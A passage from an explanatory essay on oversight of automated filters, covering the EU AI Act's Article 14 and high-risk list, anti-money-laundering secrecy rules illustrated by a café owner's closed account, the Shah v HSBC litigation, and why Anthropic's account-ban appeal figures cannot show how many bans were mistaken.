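The rules in Mekić's case give rights to the affected person, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the people who oversee a high-risk system. It requires that they can understand the system's limits and can override or stop it, and it specifically mentions automation bias.

Most of the filters in the earlier cases probably fall outside this rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, access to education and parts of policing, but not ordinary spam filtering or content moderation. The list also covers AI that assesses creditworthiness but explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A bank's software for assessing borrowers can therefore need human oversight under Article 14 while its fraud detection software does not, even though a mistaken fraud flag can leave someone without money for rent.

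The Act treats cybersecurity similarly. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. This exclusion is reasonable because an intrusion detector may have to act in seconds and lawmakers didn't want to discourage its use. A tool that watches employees for insider threats might still be covered, because the high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

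The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply, including to fraud detection.

### When the law requires silence

Banks monitor payments for signs of money laundering and must report suspicions to the authorities. EU law forbids them to tell the customer that they have made a report, or that they are or may be analysing the customer's transactions for a possible report. In the UK, bank staff who tip off a customer can go to prison for up to two years.

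The reason is that a launderer who hears about a report can move the money, destroy records and warn accomplices before the police act. The evidence and the money may then be permanently out of reach, whereas an attacker who learns that an AI filter has blocked a request can only try again.

Suppose a café owner sells a van for cash and pays €14,000 into the bank. The bank's filter flags the deposit, an analyst finds it suspicious, and the bank files a report and later decides to close the account. The owner gets a letter with a closing date and no explanation. A receipt for the van might have settled the matter, but the owner doesn't know that the deposit was flagged. The café still has to pay its staff, and the next bank may ask why the last one closed the account.

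The owner has received notice but no reason. The law requires secrecy only about the report and the analysis, so a bank could explain closures unrelated to either. But if it explained all of those, customers would soon learn that an unexplained closure involved a report or an analysis. A cautious bank therefore has a motive to explain very little to anyone.

The right of access that Mekić used to get his records would probably not help the owner either, because EU anti-money-laundering law requires member states to restrict that right for suspicion reports.

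Going to court is possible but hard. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC's private bank in London for more than $300 million after it delayed several of his transfers on suspicion of money laundering. He blamed his losses on the delays and on the bank's refusal to explain them. In 2010 an appeal court ruled that the bank had to prove its staff had really been suspicious. The bank proved this, and in 2012 the High Court dismissed the claim and accepted that a bank may withhold information to avoid tipping off a customer.

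In the UK, bank customers have a cheaper route: they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. It can look at evidence the bank isn't allowed to show the customer, much as the Amsterdam judges read X's notes in full. This lets someone outside the bank catch a careless decision, but the customer still can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about.

### What appeal figures can show

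People who lose access to an online account are more likely to fill in the company's appeal form than to go to court or to an ombudsman. Anthropic reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Users therefore appealed 3.6% of bans, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded.

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those Anthropic banned, so the low success rate doesn't show that about 97% of the bans were right. Appealing takes a spammer almost no effort, so many may try it, and their failed appeals lower the success rate without showing anything about honest users. Someone banned by mistake may open an account with another company instead of appealing.

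The low appeal rate doesn't show that most users accepted the decision either. If many of the accounts were created in bulk, their owners would make new ones instead of appealing. Other users may have missed the email or expected an appeal to fail.

The success rate also depends on how well reviewers recognise mistakes. If they lack context or tend to trust the original flag, they will reject good appeals, and the published figures will make the filter look more accurate than it is.

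The following calculation uses invented appeal and recognition rates and assumes that Anthropic reversed only mistaken bans.

| | Users often appeal and reviewers are good | Users rarely appeal and reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bans | 3,800 | 68,000 |
| Share of all bans | 0.26% | 4.7% |
| Share of mistaken bans that users appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 90% | 50% |
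| Reversals | About 1,700 | 1,700 |

Both columns fit Anthropic's figures, although the second has about 18 times as many mistaken bans. On the same assumption, the figures show only that at least 1,700 bans, or 0.12% of the total, were mistaken.

As with closed security alerts, Anthropic would need a blind check of a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, to estimate the real rate. It could also ask the users in that sample for their side, since only they will know some of the missing context.
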